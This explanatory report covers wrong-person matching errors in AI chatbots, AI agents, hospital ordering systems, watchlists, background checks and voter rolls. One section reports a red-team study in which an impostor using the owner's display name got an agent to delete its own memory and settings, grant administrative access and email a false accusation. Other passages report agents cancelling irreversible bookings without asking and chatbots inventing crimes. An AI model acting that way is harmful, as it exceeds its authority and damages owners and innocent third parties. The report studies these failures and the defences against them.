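Calibration also depends on the base rate. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a test in which half the pairs are true matches, and it gives a pair a 99 percent chance of being a match. If the bank uses the model where only one pair in 10,000 is a true match, a pair with the same score has about a 1 percent chance of being one. A bank should therefore adjust the scores using labelled pairs from its own screening before setting a threshold.

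### Answers that combine two people

A chatbot or AI search engine can answer a question about a person in two ways. It can search for web pages that contain the name and have a language model summarize passages from them. If the passages concern two people with the same name, the model may write about them as one. The chatbot or search engine can also answer from what the model learned in training. The model stores associations between words rather than a separate file for each person, so the facts it associates with a common name can come from several people.

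The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac found out about such a mistake in December 2025, after the Sipekne'katik First Nation, north of Halifax, had cancelled his concert. It had read an "AI Overview", the summary that Google places above its search results. According to the radio station CKOM, MacIsaac says the summary listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child online and assault causing bodily harm. The First Nation later apologised publicly.

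MacIsaac told The Canadian Press at the time that the claims came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. Google replied that its summaries change often and that it improves them using cases where they got web pages wrong. In February 2026 MacIsaac sued the company in Ontario. The Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google* reports that he is seeking $1.5 million and argues that Google should have foreseen that others would repeat the claims.

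When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. The privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. It had searched newspaper archives for another man whose crimes ChatGPT might have attributed to Holmen, and found none. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, replied that the complaint concerned an older version and that it had since added web search, which it said makes answers more accurate.

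If MacIsaac's account is right, Google's summary made a wrong-person error, because the convictions were real but belonged to somebody else. ChatGPT seems to have invented the murder story about Holmen, which is closer to a listing error. Requiring a source for every claim would have stopped the murder story, since no article reported it, but the claims about MacIsaac could still have passed, with links to genuine news reports. To catch that mistake, someone would also have had to compare the convicted man's first name, age or occupation with MacIsaac's.

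Web search may therefore reduce invented facts more than mix-ups. Yoonsang Lee, Xi Ye and Eunsol Choi tested mix-ups in *AmbigDocs* (2024). They used Wikipedia's lists of people and things that share a name, gave language models documents about several with the same name, and asked questions such as where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often merged facts about different people or gave one answer without making clear who it was about, though newer models may do better.

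Language models can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still not ask what the user meant. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 had more than one possible meaning. Some were about shared names, such as "Who is Ben Stone?", which fits several unrelated characters. When Su and Cardie asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified the majority of the ambiguous ones. When they just asked the question itself, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5 percent of the time. Giving the models relevant passages made them ask even less often. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study didn't count how many answers were about the wrong person.

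### A stranger's number as a helpline

A chatbot can also send a caller to the wrong person. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that a man waiting for a train in northern England had asked WhatsApp's AI assistant for the train company's helpline number. The assistant gave him the mobile number of a stranger in Oxfordshire. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said it doesn't train the assistant on users' registered numbers or private messages. It added that the stranger's number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as the real helpline number.

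The model may have learned the man's number from a website, or it may have started with the right digits and continued with plausible ones. The result is the same for him, because invented phone numbers, unlike invented book titles, often turn out to be real. If 60 percent of the numbers that begin with those digits are in use, six out of ten wrong guesses will reach a real person.

A company can avoid this by having the software copy phone numbers from a checked directory and show none if the directory has no entry. The model would then only have to work out which company the user means. This would not help if the directory still listed a helpline's old number that now belonged to someone else.

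### How an agent picks a customer

An agent that changes a booking usually begins by searching a database for the customer's name. The search returns one or more records, each with an internal number, and the agent sends one of those numbers to the program that makes the change. The number identifies exactly one record, so the change goes through without an error message even if the record belongs to a different customer with the same name.

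In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when two records fit a request. One of their 16 tasks was to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. They varied what the search returned and recorded how often the agent carried out the irreversible request without asking the user. They tested 36 earlier models and three that were new in October 2026, from Anthropic and OpenAI.

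| Records that fit | What the search returns | Earlier models that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One | That record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | One record; the tool's description says it returns only the first match | 84% | 38–81% |
| Two | One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
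| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models did much better when the result contained a warning. When it gave a count of two records, they always opened the second one and then did not act. Most earlier models could report the count correctly when asked, yet many cancelled the one reservation shown. More reasoning time can help. The open model gpt-oss-120b opened the second record less than 10 percent of the time at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 90 percent at its highest.

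Even the newest models nearly always acted when the search hid the second record. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can look up is the same whether there are one or two Sophia Silvas, it must be equally likely in both cases to act without first asking the user. A more cautious agent would ask more often in both. The hotel or airline therefore has to fix the search tool, because even a better model can't react to a record it can't detect.

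A user who is confident but wrong can make the error more likely. When Zhao and colleagues had the user falsely state that there was only one such reservation, the earlier models that reliably handled the simple case acted on a count of two 78 percent of the time, up from 65 percent. A false statement about the record itself had the opposite effect. When the user said an employee had no projects but the record listed one, the models were less likely to close the account than when the user said nothing.

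Zhao and colleagues studied longer conversations by modifying a widely used test of customer-service agents for online shops. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the search returned the second customer first, earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of the conversations. If one customer in 200 shared a name and postcode with another, and the search returned the wrong one first half the time, the agent would change the wrong account in roughly one conversation in 1,600.

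### Who is giving the instruction

An agent can also mistake someone else for the person it works for. The name at the top of a message only stands for the sender, and on many services users can change it whenever they like. An impostor can therefore cause this mistake deliberately, and it could also happen by accident when two people share a name.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents misbehave on a private server. One researcher took the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent detected that the permanent user number behind the name had not changed and refused to accept the name. In a new private channel, where it had no record of the earlier conversation, the agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory and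 settings files, and gave the researcher administrative access.

In a later test, a researcher posing as the owner told the agent that a fictional man was dangerous. Because the agent mistook the researcher for its owner, it emailed the false accusation to its contacts.

These experiments show that the agent could use the right evidence, the user number, but didn't do so consistently, even though the number was available in both channels. They can't show how often agents accept a false name. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and the agent ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model that newer ones have since surpassed.

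### Building the check into the software

The most direct remedy for an ambiguous name is a search tool that returns every matching record, or at least a count. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the newest models acted nearly every time without this information and never acted when they had it. Returning every match creates a privacy risk, since an agent that sees two customers' full records could reveal one customer's details to the other.

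Zhao and colleagues also tried a tool that asks for the customer's street and returns an account only if the street matches. Agents completed almost as many tasks as they did when no double existed, as long as the customer knew the street and gave it truthfully. The check would fail for a father and son at the same address, and anyone who knew the street could pass it.

Adding a line to the agent's instructions is easier but less precise. A line that limited agents to what the user's words authorised reduced how often the earlier models acted when a count showed two records, from 54 to 9 percent. It also made most of them much less willing to act when only one record existed. Making the action reversible didn't reliably help either. In a test with 13 earlier models, those that had held back became more willing to act, and 11 of the 12 that went ahead despite a count of two told the user about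 the doubt in half of those cases or fewer.

An agent that has found two candidates should ask a question that distinguishes them, such as which city the flight leaves from. Agents don't always ask, even when they lack the information altogether. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test, Noisy-ToolBench, in which agents tended to make up missing details instead.

Models that ask users more questions can end up less accurate. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), models using the strategy with the most questions answered 59.8 percent of ambiguous questions correctly, compared with 63.5 percent for models with no special strategy. The models that asked more made about a third as many wrong assumptions, but they often repeated themselves or asked about something irrelevant, and their conversations were more than twice as long. The test questions were about general knowledge, and a customer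 who only has to choose between two bookings may find the model's question easier to answer.

Once the user has chosen, the agent should keep the record's internal number and use it for every later step. If it searches for the name again the next day, it may find the other customer. Keeping the number doesn't help if the first choice was wrong. In the shop test, agents changed the wrong account even though each account had its own identifier.

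To help an agent check who is giving it instructions, Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user number into the agent's settings, so that it applies in every channel. They did not test this, and they warn that it works only on that one service. In a stronger design, the surrounding software, rather than the model, checks who has signed in and gives the agent access only to what that person may change. An impostor with the right display name could still persuade the agent to try to delete the owner's files, but the software would block the command.

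## Checking identity again before acting

A doctor who prescribes a drug from the wrong patient's record makes much the same mistake as an AI agent that cancels the wrong customer's flight. The computer accepts the order because both patients exist, and one of them may get a drug meant for the other. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a man who lost a healthy kidney because he had the same name as a patient due for surgery. In another case, staff let a patient die without trying to revive him because they had opened someone else's record, which contained an order not to resuscitate.

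Hospitals have tested several ways of making clinicians check whose record they have open, some of them in randomised trials with thousands of clinicians.

### Counting orders for the wrong patient

Clinicians rarely report wrong-patient orders. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports suggested that an average hospital had about nine a year. Researchers now use a measure called *retract and reorder*, in which software searches a hospital's logs for an order that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10. If a doctor orders a chest X-ray for Ms Jones at 2:00, cancels it at 2:03 and orders one for Ms Johnson at 2:04, the software counts the first order as a probable wrong-patient order.

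Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, tested the measure by phoning clinicians soon after the software flagged an event. Of 223 events, 170 (76 percent) were real wrong-patient orders. The rest can include coincidences, such as a doctor cancelling a duplicate order and then placing the same order for the next patient. Using the measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, about 14 a day or 58 per 100,000 orders. Lambert (2022), in *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems*, reports that Adelman's team rated 166 of the errors as life-threatening.

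Other hospitals have since used similar searches. Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, found 15 papers on such searches published by 2021. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, counted 11,537 events among 21.4 million orders in their hospital system in 2018, or 54 per 100,000. This is close to the earlier rate, although they allowed 30 minutes for the cancellation.

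The measure counts only mistakes that clinicians notice and correct themselves, so it misses the ones that reach a patient. Spector and colleagues defend it by arguing that near misses have the same causes as harmful errors and happen up to 100 times as often. This is reasonable, but a check could affect near misses and harmful errors differently. Suppose clinicians make 100 mistakes and catch 80 of them. A new check prevents 20 mistakes, but clinicians come to rely on it and catch only 60 of the remaining 80. The measure would fall by a quarter, from 80 to 60, but 20 mistakes would still reach patients.

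### Clicking, typing and waiting

Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians, who opened the ordering screen 901,776 times between December 2010 and June 2011. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, sex and age and had to click to continue. A second group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the screen would open. A third group had no check.

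The alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 28), and typing reduced them by 40 percent (29 to 50). Because these events are so rare, their rate fell by practically the same percentages.

The click probably did less because the alert almost always shows the right patient. In a later trial, one group of clinicians made 88 errors per 100,000 ordering sessions. At that rate, clinicians confirm the right patient more than 1,100 times for every wrong one. People who see that many unnecessary warnings stop reading them, which researchers call *alert fatigue*. Typing the patient's details makes a doctor think about which patient she means, but it helps only if she types from memory, because details copied from the open record will always match it.

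Forcing people to wait can also help. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied a confirmation box that users in five emergency departments could not close for 2.5 seconds. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 percent at once and were still 25 percent below the original rate two years later, so alert fatigue had removed only part of the benefit. The study was not randomised, but the immediate drop held up in a comparison with inpatient wards.

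Doctors looked at the box for 4.2 seconds on average. Because it appeared in every ordering session, preventing one event took about 1.5 hours of their time, or nearly 1,300 boxes. Typing took longer, adding 6.6 seconds per session in the 2013 trial, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*, and 6.2 seconds at another hospital, where practised users needed only 4. At 6.6 seconds, 100,000 sessions would take an extra 183 hours. If 88 of those sessions would otherwise have contained an error and typing prevented 40 percent of them, preventing each error would take about 5 hours. A hospital could save time by requiring typing only for dangerous drugs.

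### Allowing only one open record

Electronic record systems often let doctors keep several patients' records open at once, which seems an obvious way to mix patients up. In 2016, US federal guidance recommended a limit of one open record at a time, mainly on expert advice. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues tested this limit in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), a randomised trial of 3,356 clinicians in New York, who placed 12.1 million orders. Half could open one record at a time and half could open up to four.

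| Setting | Errors per 100,000 sessions, one record allowed | Errors per 100,000 sessions, up to four allowed | Sessions with only one record open, when four were allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 83.4% |
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 66.2% |

The limit made no significant difference in any setting. Clinicians who could open four records usually opened just one, so the two groups often worked in the same way, which weakens the trial. This was much less true in emergency departments, but the limit made no significant difference there either. The results there are compatible with a change of up to about 20 percent in either direction.

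Limiting clinicians to one open record may not prevent wrong-patient orders that follow an interruption. From interviews with clinicians, Spector and colleagues report that interruptions caused 81 percent of wrong-patient orders, while clicking on a neighbouring name in a list caused only 11 percent. Suppose a nurse asks a doctor about another patient. The doctor has to close the first record and open the second, and she can still forget to reopen the first before placing her next order.

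The limit also led some clinicians to take risks. Weatherford and colleagues describe people who got around it by borrowing a colleague's login or giving orders by word of mouth. Their revision of the federal guidance drops the recommendation.

### Photographs and clearer names

A patient's photograph at the top of the record doesn't interrupt anyone. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.56 million orders from a Boston emergency department that had begun to photograph patients at registration, using equipment that cost less than $1,600. There were 133 retract-and-reorder events per 100,000 orders when the record had a photograph, 28 percent fewer than the 186 when it didn't. After adjustment for differences between the patients and other factors, the odds of such an event were 43 percent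 lower with a photograph.

The study did not randomize which patients were photographed. The sickest patients were less likely to have a picture, and doctors also made fewer wrong-patient errors with them, which is one reason the adjusted effect is larger than the raw one. Other, unrecorded differences could have biased the result in either direction. Salmasian and colleagues found a 23 percent reduction across all 27.6 million orders in the hospital.

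Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found a similar effect in three children's hospitals in the south-eastern United States. After adjustment, the odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 40 percent lower with a photograph. Black and Hispanic children were less likely to have a photograph, so they got less of any protection the photographs offered. The hospitals did not photograph babies under six months, who are among the hardest patients to tell apart.

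A more recent trial showed clinicians the patient's photograph in a banner at the top of the record, in a pop-up they had to click, in both places or not at all. *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that all three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders. The banner worked as well as the pop-up, and using both was not significantly better than using the banner alone. Syfrah (2018) reproduces the registry entry for what appears to be the same trial, which began in November 2021 at three medical centres, assigned clinicians at random and lists an enrolment of 10,426. AHRQ gives no effect sizes, but random assignment makes it much more likely that the photographs caused the improvement.

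A photograph works well here because the doctor has usually just seen the patient, and comparing a picture with a face she remembers is much easier than comparing two pictures of strangers. A photograph would help less with a patient she has never met.

Hospitals have reduced errors with newborns by giving them more distinct temporary names. Many hospitals used names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson", which are easy to confuse. A 50-bed intensive care unit switched to names that include the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", and numbered twins "1Wendysgirl" and "2Wendysgirl". *Use of temporary names for newborns and associated risks* (2015) reports a 36 percent fall in retract-and-reorder events after the switch. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 3 to 58 percent, and the study compared only the periods before and after the change. But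 the clearer names take clinicians no extra time, and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required them since January 2019.

### Checks that use something the doctor wasn't looking at

Lambert and his colleagues tried software that asked for a diagnosis, without mentioning identity, when a doctor chose a drug and the patient's record listed no condition that the drug treats. If a doctor chose a diabetes drug and the record didn't list diabetes, for example, the diagnosis could be missing, or the doctor could have the wrong record open.

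After hospitals in New York and Chicago introduced the check, doctors more often abandoned an order before signing it and then placed it for another patient. The rate rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000. The retract-and-reorder rate, which measures corrections made after signing, didn't change significantly. Doctors may have noticed more of their mistakes early, but that should have left fewer to correct after signing. The study had no randomised control group, and the pandemic disrupted the New York hospitals while it was running.

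A nurse can scan the barcode on a patient's wristband at the bedside before giving a drug or taking blood. In one analysis that Weatherford and colleagues cite, hospitals with electronic identification put one patient's blood in a tube labelled for another less than a third as often as hospitals that checked by hand. Some staff avoid the extra walk by scanning a copy of the wristband somewhere else. The computer then compares the copy with the order, and nobody has checked who is in the bed. A palm scan is harder to bypass this way because the patient has to be there. The revised guidance recommends palm scans among other biometric checks, although the evidence for these checks is weaker than for barcodes and photographs.

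### When a person reviews the computer's match

In the hospital trials, a computer prompted users to check their own choices. In other settings, people often have to check the computer's choice, such as when an analyst decides whether a watchlist alert is correct. Automation bias can make this review less useful, because reviewers may accept a false match the software suggested or miss a true one it didn't flag.

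In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same or different. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source the volunteers believed they came from. The labels did not make the volunteers worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but they changed how much similarity the volunteers required before calling a pair a match.

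Suppose a reviewer working alone would wrongly accept 20 of 100 lookalikes. If the label "same person" makes her more lenient, she might accept 35. Lookalikes are hard to judge even without a label. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) gave people lists of lookalikes from a system that screens passport applications. Students made errors on more than half of the searches for adults. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better, so ordinary practice wasn't enough. Specially trained examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

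Experts can also do no better than software when both have the same numbers. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes experiments in which Strylewicz and Doctor altered blood-sugar results to imitate swapped samples. Given an altered result and an unaltered one, their program would pick the altered one 79 percent of the time, and the laboratory experts at most 73 percent. In a second experiment, the program beat 7 of 11 experts and did no worse than the others.

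A reviewer needs a new detail to tell listed passengers from their namesakes, because rereading details that already agree can't separate them, however careful she is. Suppose an airline's software produces 1,000 possible matches on name and date of birth, and 40 of those passengers are the listed people. The reviewer then checks each passenger's birthplace against the list. If it agrees for 90 percent of the listed people and 1 percent of the others, she can rule out about 950 of the 960 innocent passengers. She would also wrongly rule out 4 listed people whose birthplace was recorded incorrectly, so she should look further before clearing anyone on birthplace alone.

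A reviewer with the same file can still help if the software did not use part of it, such as the birth years in Sergio Ramirez's case. If the software already uses everything in the file, the reviewer needs information from outside it.

Secure Flight's analysts have other government records, so they can clear passengers whom the software can't. The 20-second checks reported for Lavender and witness identifications made after a face search add much less to the original identification.

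New information about identity can also come from test results. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, used blood counts from a German hospital to train models to detect mislabelled samples. Even when a label matches the order, the blood may be unlike the patient's earlier samples.

### Khaled el-Masri

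On 31 December 2003, Macedonian border officials stopped Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen of Lebanese descent who was on a bus to Skopje. Agents held him in a hotel for 23 days, questioned him about links to terrorism and refused to let him contact the German embassy. They then handed him to a CIA team, which beat him at Skopje airport and flew him to Afghanistan. The CIA held him there for four months and released him in Albania on 28 May 2004.

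The European Court of Human Rights found these facts proved beyond reasonable doubt in *El-Masri v. the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012). It held Macedonia responsible for El-Masri's torture at the airport and for his detention, including the months in Afghanistan, and awarded him €60,000.

News reports attributed Khaled el-Masri's detention to confusion over his name. The 9/11 Commission's report describes a Khalid al-Masri who met two of the future plotters on a train in Germany and talked to them about fighting in Chechnya. The two names are spellings of the same Arabic name, and the surname, which means "the Egyptian", is common. The court's judgment was about what happened to el-Masri, and the public record doesn't fully explain why the CIA wanted him. If the news reports are right, his detention was a wrong-person error.

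To tell whether Khaled el-Masri was the man on the train, officials needed information about that man, such as his age, his address or a description from somebody who had met him. Studying el-Masri's passport more closely could only have confirmed that he was el-Masri, which was never in doubt. One of the two plotters, Ramzi Binalshibh, had been in American custody since 2002, so interrogators could have shown him a photograph of el-Masri. Macedonia also had 23 days to ask German officials what they knew about their own citizen.

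The case also shows the danger of continuing after the first mistake. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on CIA detention says the agency's inspector general concluded in 2007 that the CIA had lacked sufficient intelligence to seize him and that his long detention was unjustified. Better name matching could not have supplied the missing evidence.

### How far the hospital results apply elsewhere

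The hospital results are most relevant to people who do similar work. A bank clerk who answers a phone call and then returns to the wrong customer's account makes the same mistake as a doctor who opens the wrong patient's record after an interruption. Typing the customer's initials or seeing a photograph might help the clerk too, although the trials tested only clinicians.

These checks are less relevant to deciding whether an alert is correct. The doctor knows which patient she means, so the check only has to remind her. A border officer has usually never met the person on the watchlist, so typing that person's initials would just repeat what the record says. A photograph gives the officer something to compare with the traveller, but people are much worse at matching a stranger's face to a picture than at recognising somebody they know.

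Habit can also lead people to reject a correct match. Clinicians get used to clicking "yes" because they almost always have the right record open, but in sanctions screening nearly every alert is false, so an analyst may get used to clicking "no". The same inattention that lets a wrong order through in a hospital could let a payment to a sanctioned company through in a bank.

Most patients want staff to know who they are, so a nurse can ask a conscious patient for a name and date of birth. But a suspect may lie, and an impostor may have learned the right answers. Officials then need evidence that the person can't make up, such as fingerprints, which they can compare with those of the intended person. Officials should also check a denial, because it may be true. When Robert Dillon mentioned his scar, for example, the officer could have looked for it in the video.

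The hardest case is a person who doesn't know they have been matched. A bank can often solve this by contacting the customer before it closes an account. Police may have good reason not to warn a suspect, but they can look for records of where that person was at the time. If they can't do this without revealing the investigation, they should treat the match as unconfirmed.

The extra time is much easier to justify outside hospitals. Six seconds per order adds up when doctors place millions of orders, but arrests based on a computer match are rare. An extra hour of checking for each of the 122 arrests in Western Australia's face-recognition trial would have taken about five days in total, while Angela Lipps alone lost more than five months.

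Sometimes officials don't have an hour to check, for instance if a possible match is about to board a plane. They can then take a step they can undo, such as delaying the passenger, while they look for the missing information. The delay should have a time limit, because el-Masri's detention also began with officials holding him while they asked questions about him.

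## Measuring wrong matches and correcting them

Even a careful check before acting misses some mistakes, so an organisation needs to count its wrong matches and be able to undo them. Counting is hard because a false match looks just like a true one in the file, and a missed match isn't recorded at all.

### Four ways to count errors

The simplest way to measure wrong matches is to have people check a random sample of matches. If reviewers find 10 mistakes in 200 matches, the false discovery rate is probably between 2 and 9 percent. The reviewers need information that the program didn't have.

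Sampling works badly for missed matches. Suppose two files cover the same 1,000 people and a program finds 900 of the 1,000 true matches. The other 100 are among almost a million unlinked pairs, so a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 pairs to find one of them. Checking only the pairs that scored just below the threshold is much quicker but overlooks true matches that scored very low or that blocking left out.

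An organisation can also plant test records whose correct matches it knows, as TSA's contractor did before Secure Flight started. Testers can use these records to measure missed matches directly, and reuse them after every change to the software. The results are less reliable if the testers misjudge what real errors look like.

If some records contain a reliable identifier, researchers can hide it from the program and use it afterwards to check the program's matches. The Social Security digits in Iowa's Crosscheck list were used this way. This method tests the program on real errors, but it often covers only some of the records, as it did in Iowa. Records with a good identifier may also be more accurate in other ways.

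Statistical methods can estimate how many links are wrong without checking them against known answers. A scoring program gives each link a probability of being right, so if 1,000 links have an average probability of 95 percent, about 50 should be wrong. But this estimate relies on the same assumptions as the links. A program that gives too much weight to details that relatives share will link a father's record to his son's and give that link a very high probability of being right.

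### Estimating false links with invented people

Robach, Hof and van de Wiel (2025), in *False Discovery Estimation in Record Linkage*, proposed a way to estimate the false discovery rate that works with any linkage program. They adapted it from protein research, where scientists mix decoys into the data and count how many their software picks. It has five steps:

1. Take the larger of the two files and generate artificial records equal to 10 percent of its size. Their values should be about as common, and occur in similar combinations, as those in the real records.
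2. Add the artificial records to the file and run the linkage program as usual.
3. Count the links to artificial records. All of these links are false, because no real person stands behind them.
4. Multiply that count by 10, since there are ten real records for each artificial one, and divide by the number of links between real records.
5. Repeat the process with new artificial records and average the results.

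Suppose the larger file has 10,000 records. The program makes 5,000 links between real records and links 40 of the 1,000 artificial records, or 4 percent. About 400 of the 5,000 links should then be false, a false discovery rate of 8 percent.

Robach and colleagues tested the method on an Italian household survey and an American survey of older people. In both, some people were interviewed more than once, years apart, and identifiers showed which records belonged to the same person. The researchers hid the identifiers, linked the records on four or five fields such as sex, birth year and region, and compared the estimates with the truth.

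| Survey and program | True share of wrong links | Estimate from artificial records | Program's own estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Italian, BRL | 23% | 20% | None |
| Italian, fastLink | 70% | 64% | 13% |
| Italian, FlexRL | 42% | 43% | 32% |
| American, fastLink | 49% | 63% | 35% |
| American, FlexRL | 10% | 8% | 29% |

Across all the tests, the estimates were off by about 15 percent of the true value on average, so a true rate of 20 percent might come out as 17 or 23. The programs' own estimates were off by 20 to 200 percent. The new method is accurate enough to show that a set of links is unusable, but too rough to distinguish a rate of 8 percent from one of 10.

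The estimate can also help choose a threshold. In another test on the Italian survey, a stricter threshold cut FlexRL's estimated rate from 39 to 18 percent. The strictest threshold available for fastLink cut its rate only from 75 to 65 percent, so no threshold would have made its links reliable.

The method did worse with few fields or small files. The American survey had only four fields to compare, and the method's estimate for fastLink there was 14 points too high, while fastLink's own estimate was too low by about the same amount. In some very small files, the estimated rate exceeded 100 percent.

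The invented people also have no relatives, so their records resemble a real person's only by chance. A real file may contain a father and son with the same name and address, so the method probably underestimates false links within families. It doesn't estimate missed matches, and it can't identify which links are wrong.

### Why complaints miss most errors

Complaints are easy to count, but they cover only the errors that somebody notices and has time to pursue. People often can't tell what caused their trouble, because airport searches can be random and the government's general policy is not to confirm or deny that anyone is listed. Of the 370 people who complained in 2022 of being on the list, only 9 were on it.

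GAO found that only 21 of roughly 20,000 applications for redress from American citizens and residents between December 2021 and September 2023 came from people whom the government had mistaken for someone on the watchlist. If TSA's false positive rate was still about 0.002 percent and 2 million people flew each day, airports would have had about 26,500 wrong matches in that time. Even if each affected passenger was wrongly matched ten times, about 2,650 people would have been affected. The comparison is rough because the rate is a decade older than the applications and includes foreign travellers, but it suggests that very few misidentified passengers apply for redress.

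### Background checks compared with fingerprint records

American employers and landlords buy criminal background checks from private companies, which usually match records to people by name, alias and date of birth. Maryland Today's *Study Shows Background Checks Don't Always Check Out* describes how two criminologists, Sarah Lageson and Robert Stewart, tested the results. They obtained official New Jersey records for 101 people, in which the state had linked arrests and charges to each person's fingerprints. They then ordered a check on each person from a regulated company and looked each one up on an unregulated "people search" service.

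| Share of the 101 people | Regulated company | Unregulated service |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one charge wrongly reported | 60% | 50% |
| At least one charge missing | 90% | 92% |

These figures count people with at least one error, not the share of charges that were wrong, and a person with 20 charges has many more chances of an error than a person with one. Nearly everyone in the study also had a criminal record, since a check can't omit charges from someone who has none. The rates therefore don't apply to job applicants in general. But the study shows that a single check can both leave out a person's own charges and include somebody else's.

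One participant had two drug convictions from decades earlier. He had once used an alias, and another man with a long record had used a similar one. The checks listed the other man's charges, including attempted murder, as his, and for decades he had trouble finding a decent job.

### Wisconsin voters who had not moved

Election officials often send a notice to people they think have moved, and may treat a lack of reply as confirmation of the move. Wisconsin sent postcards to such voters and listed those who didn't reply in special poll books, but still let them vote if they turned up. Morse, Huber and colleagues (2021), in *The Racial Burden of Voter List Maintenance Errors*, used the poll books to find out how many of them voted.

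At least 4 percent of the people in the poll books voted at the address they had supposedly left, and minority voters were twice as likely as white voters to do so. This count misses people who had stayed at their address but didn't vote. If half of those who had stayed voted, the true error rate was 8 percent. The racial difference in errors could be larger or smaller than twofold if turnout differed between the groups.

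Some of these may have been wrong-person errors, in which a namesake's change of address was added to the voter's record. Others may have come from the voter's own data, such as a second address. The counts don't separate the two. The postcards could also have added to the racial difference if they reached some homes less reliably than others. Mail service can be unreliable in apartment buildings, so a tenant's failure to reply is weaker evidence of a move than a homeowner's.

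### Voters flagged as noncitizens

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs SAVE, a service that agencies long used mainly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In 2025 USCIS added Social Security data so that states could check whole voter rolls at once. States checked 60 million registrations in a year, according to PBS's *Critics fear a midterm purge*.

The Texas Tribune, in a joint investigation with ProPublica, explained how SAVE can mistake a citizen for a noncitizen. It first checks Social Security records, which are often out of date because many immigrants get a Social Security number well before they become citizens. If those records don't show citizenship, SAVE searches other databases. Some of the best information is in the Department of Homeland Security's own files, but finding it requires an immigration number, which voter rolls don't contain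 and SAVE can't always locate.

When SAVE flags a naturalised voter in this way, it makes a listing error, because it has identified the right person but recorded the wrong citizenship. But the cause is a missed match, since SAVE has failed to connect her with her naturalisation record.

The next table gives results from five counties. In Texas, people proved their citizenship or officials found proof in state files. Missouri shortened its lists after SAVE's data improved.

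| County | Voters first flagged | Later cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Denton, Texas | 84 | 12 |
| Travis, Texas | 97 | 11 |
| Moore, Texas | 11 | 6 |
| Boone, Missouri | 74 | 41 |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 558 |

The error rate depends heavily on how one counts the people whose status is unknown. Of the 84 voters flagged in Denton County, 12 proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their forms that they were not, and election workers had registered them anyway. The status of the other 58 was unclear. Citizens therefore made up between 14 and 83 percent of those flagged. They made up 46 percent of the 26 whose status was clear, but people who can prove their citizenship have more reason to reply.

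The source that officials check also matters. Travis County first learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had shown proof of citizenship to the state's public safety department. It later put the number at 65 in a filing described by The Washington Times (2026). Across the 97 Texas counties that gave data to the Tribune and ProPublica, the known error rate was just over 5 percent. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) reports that an examination of the program put the share of citizens at 22 percent.

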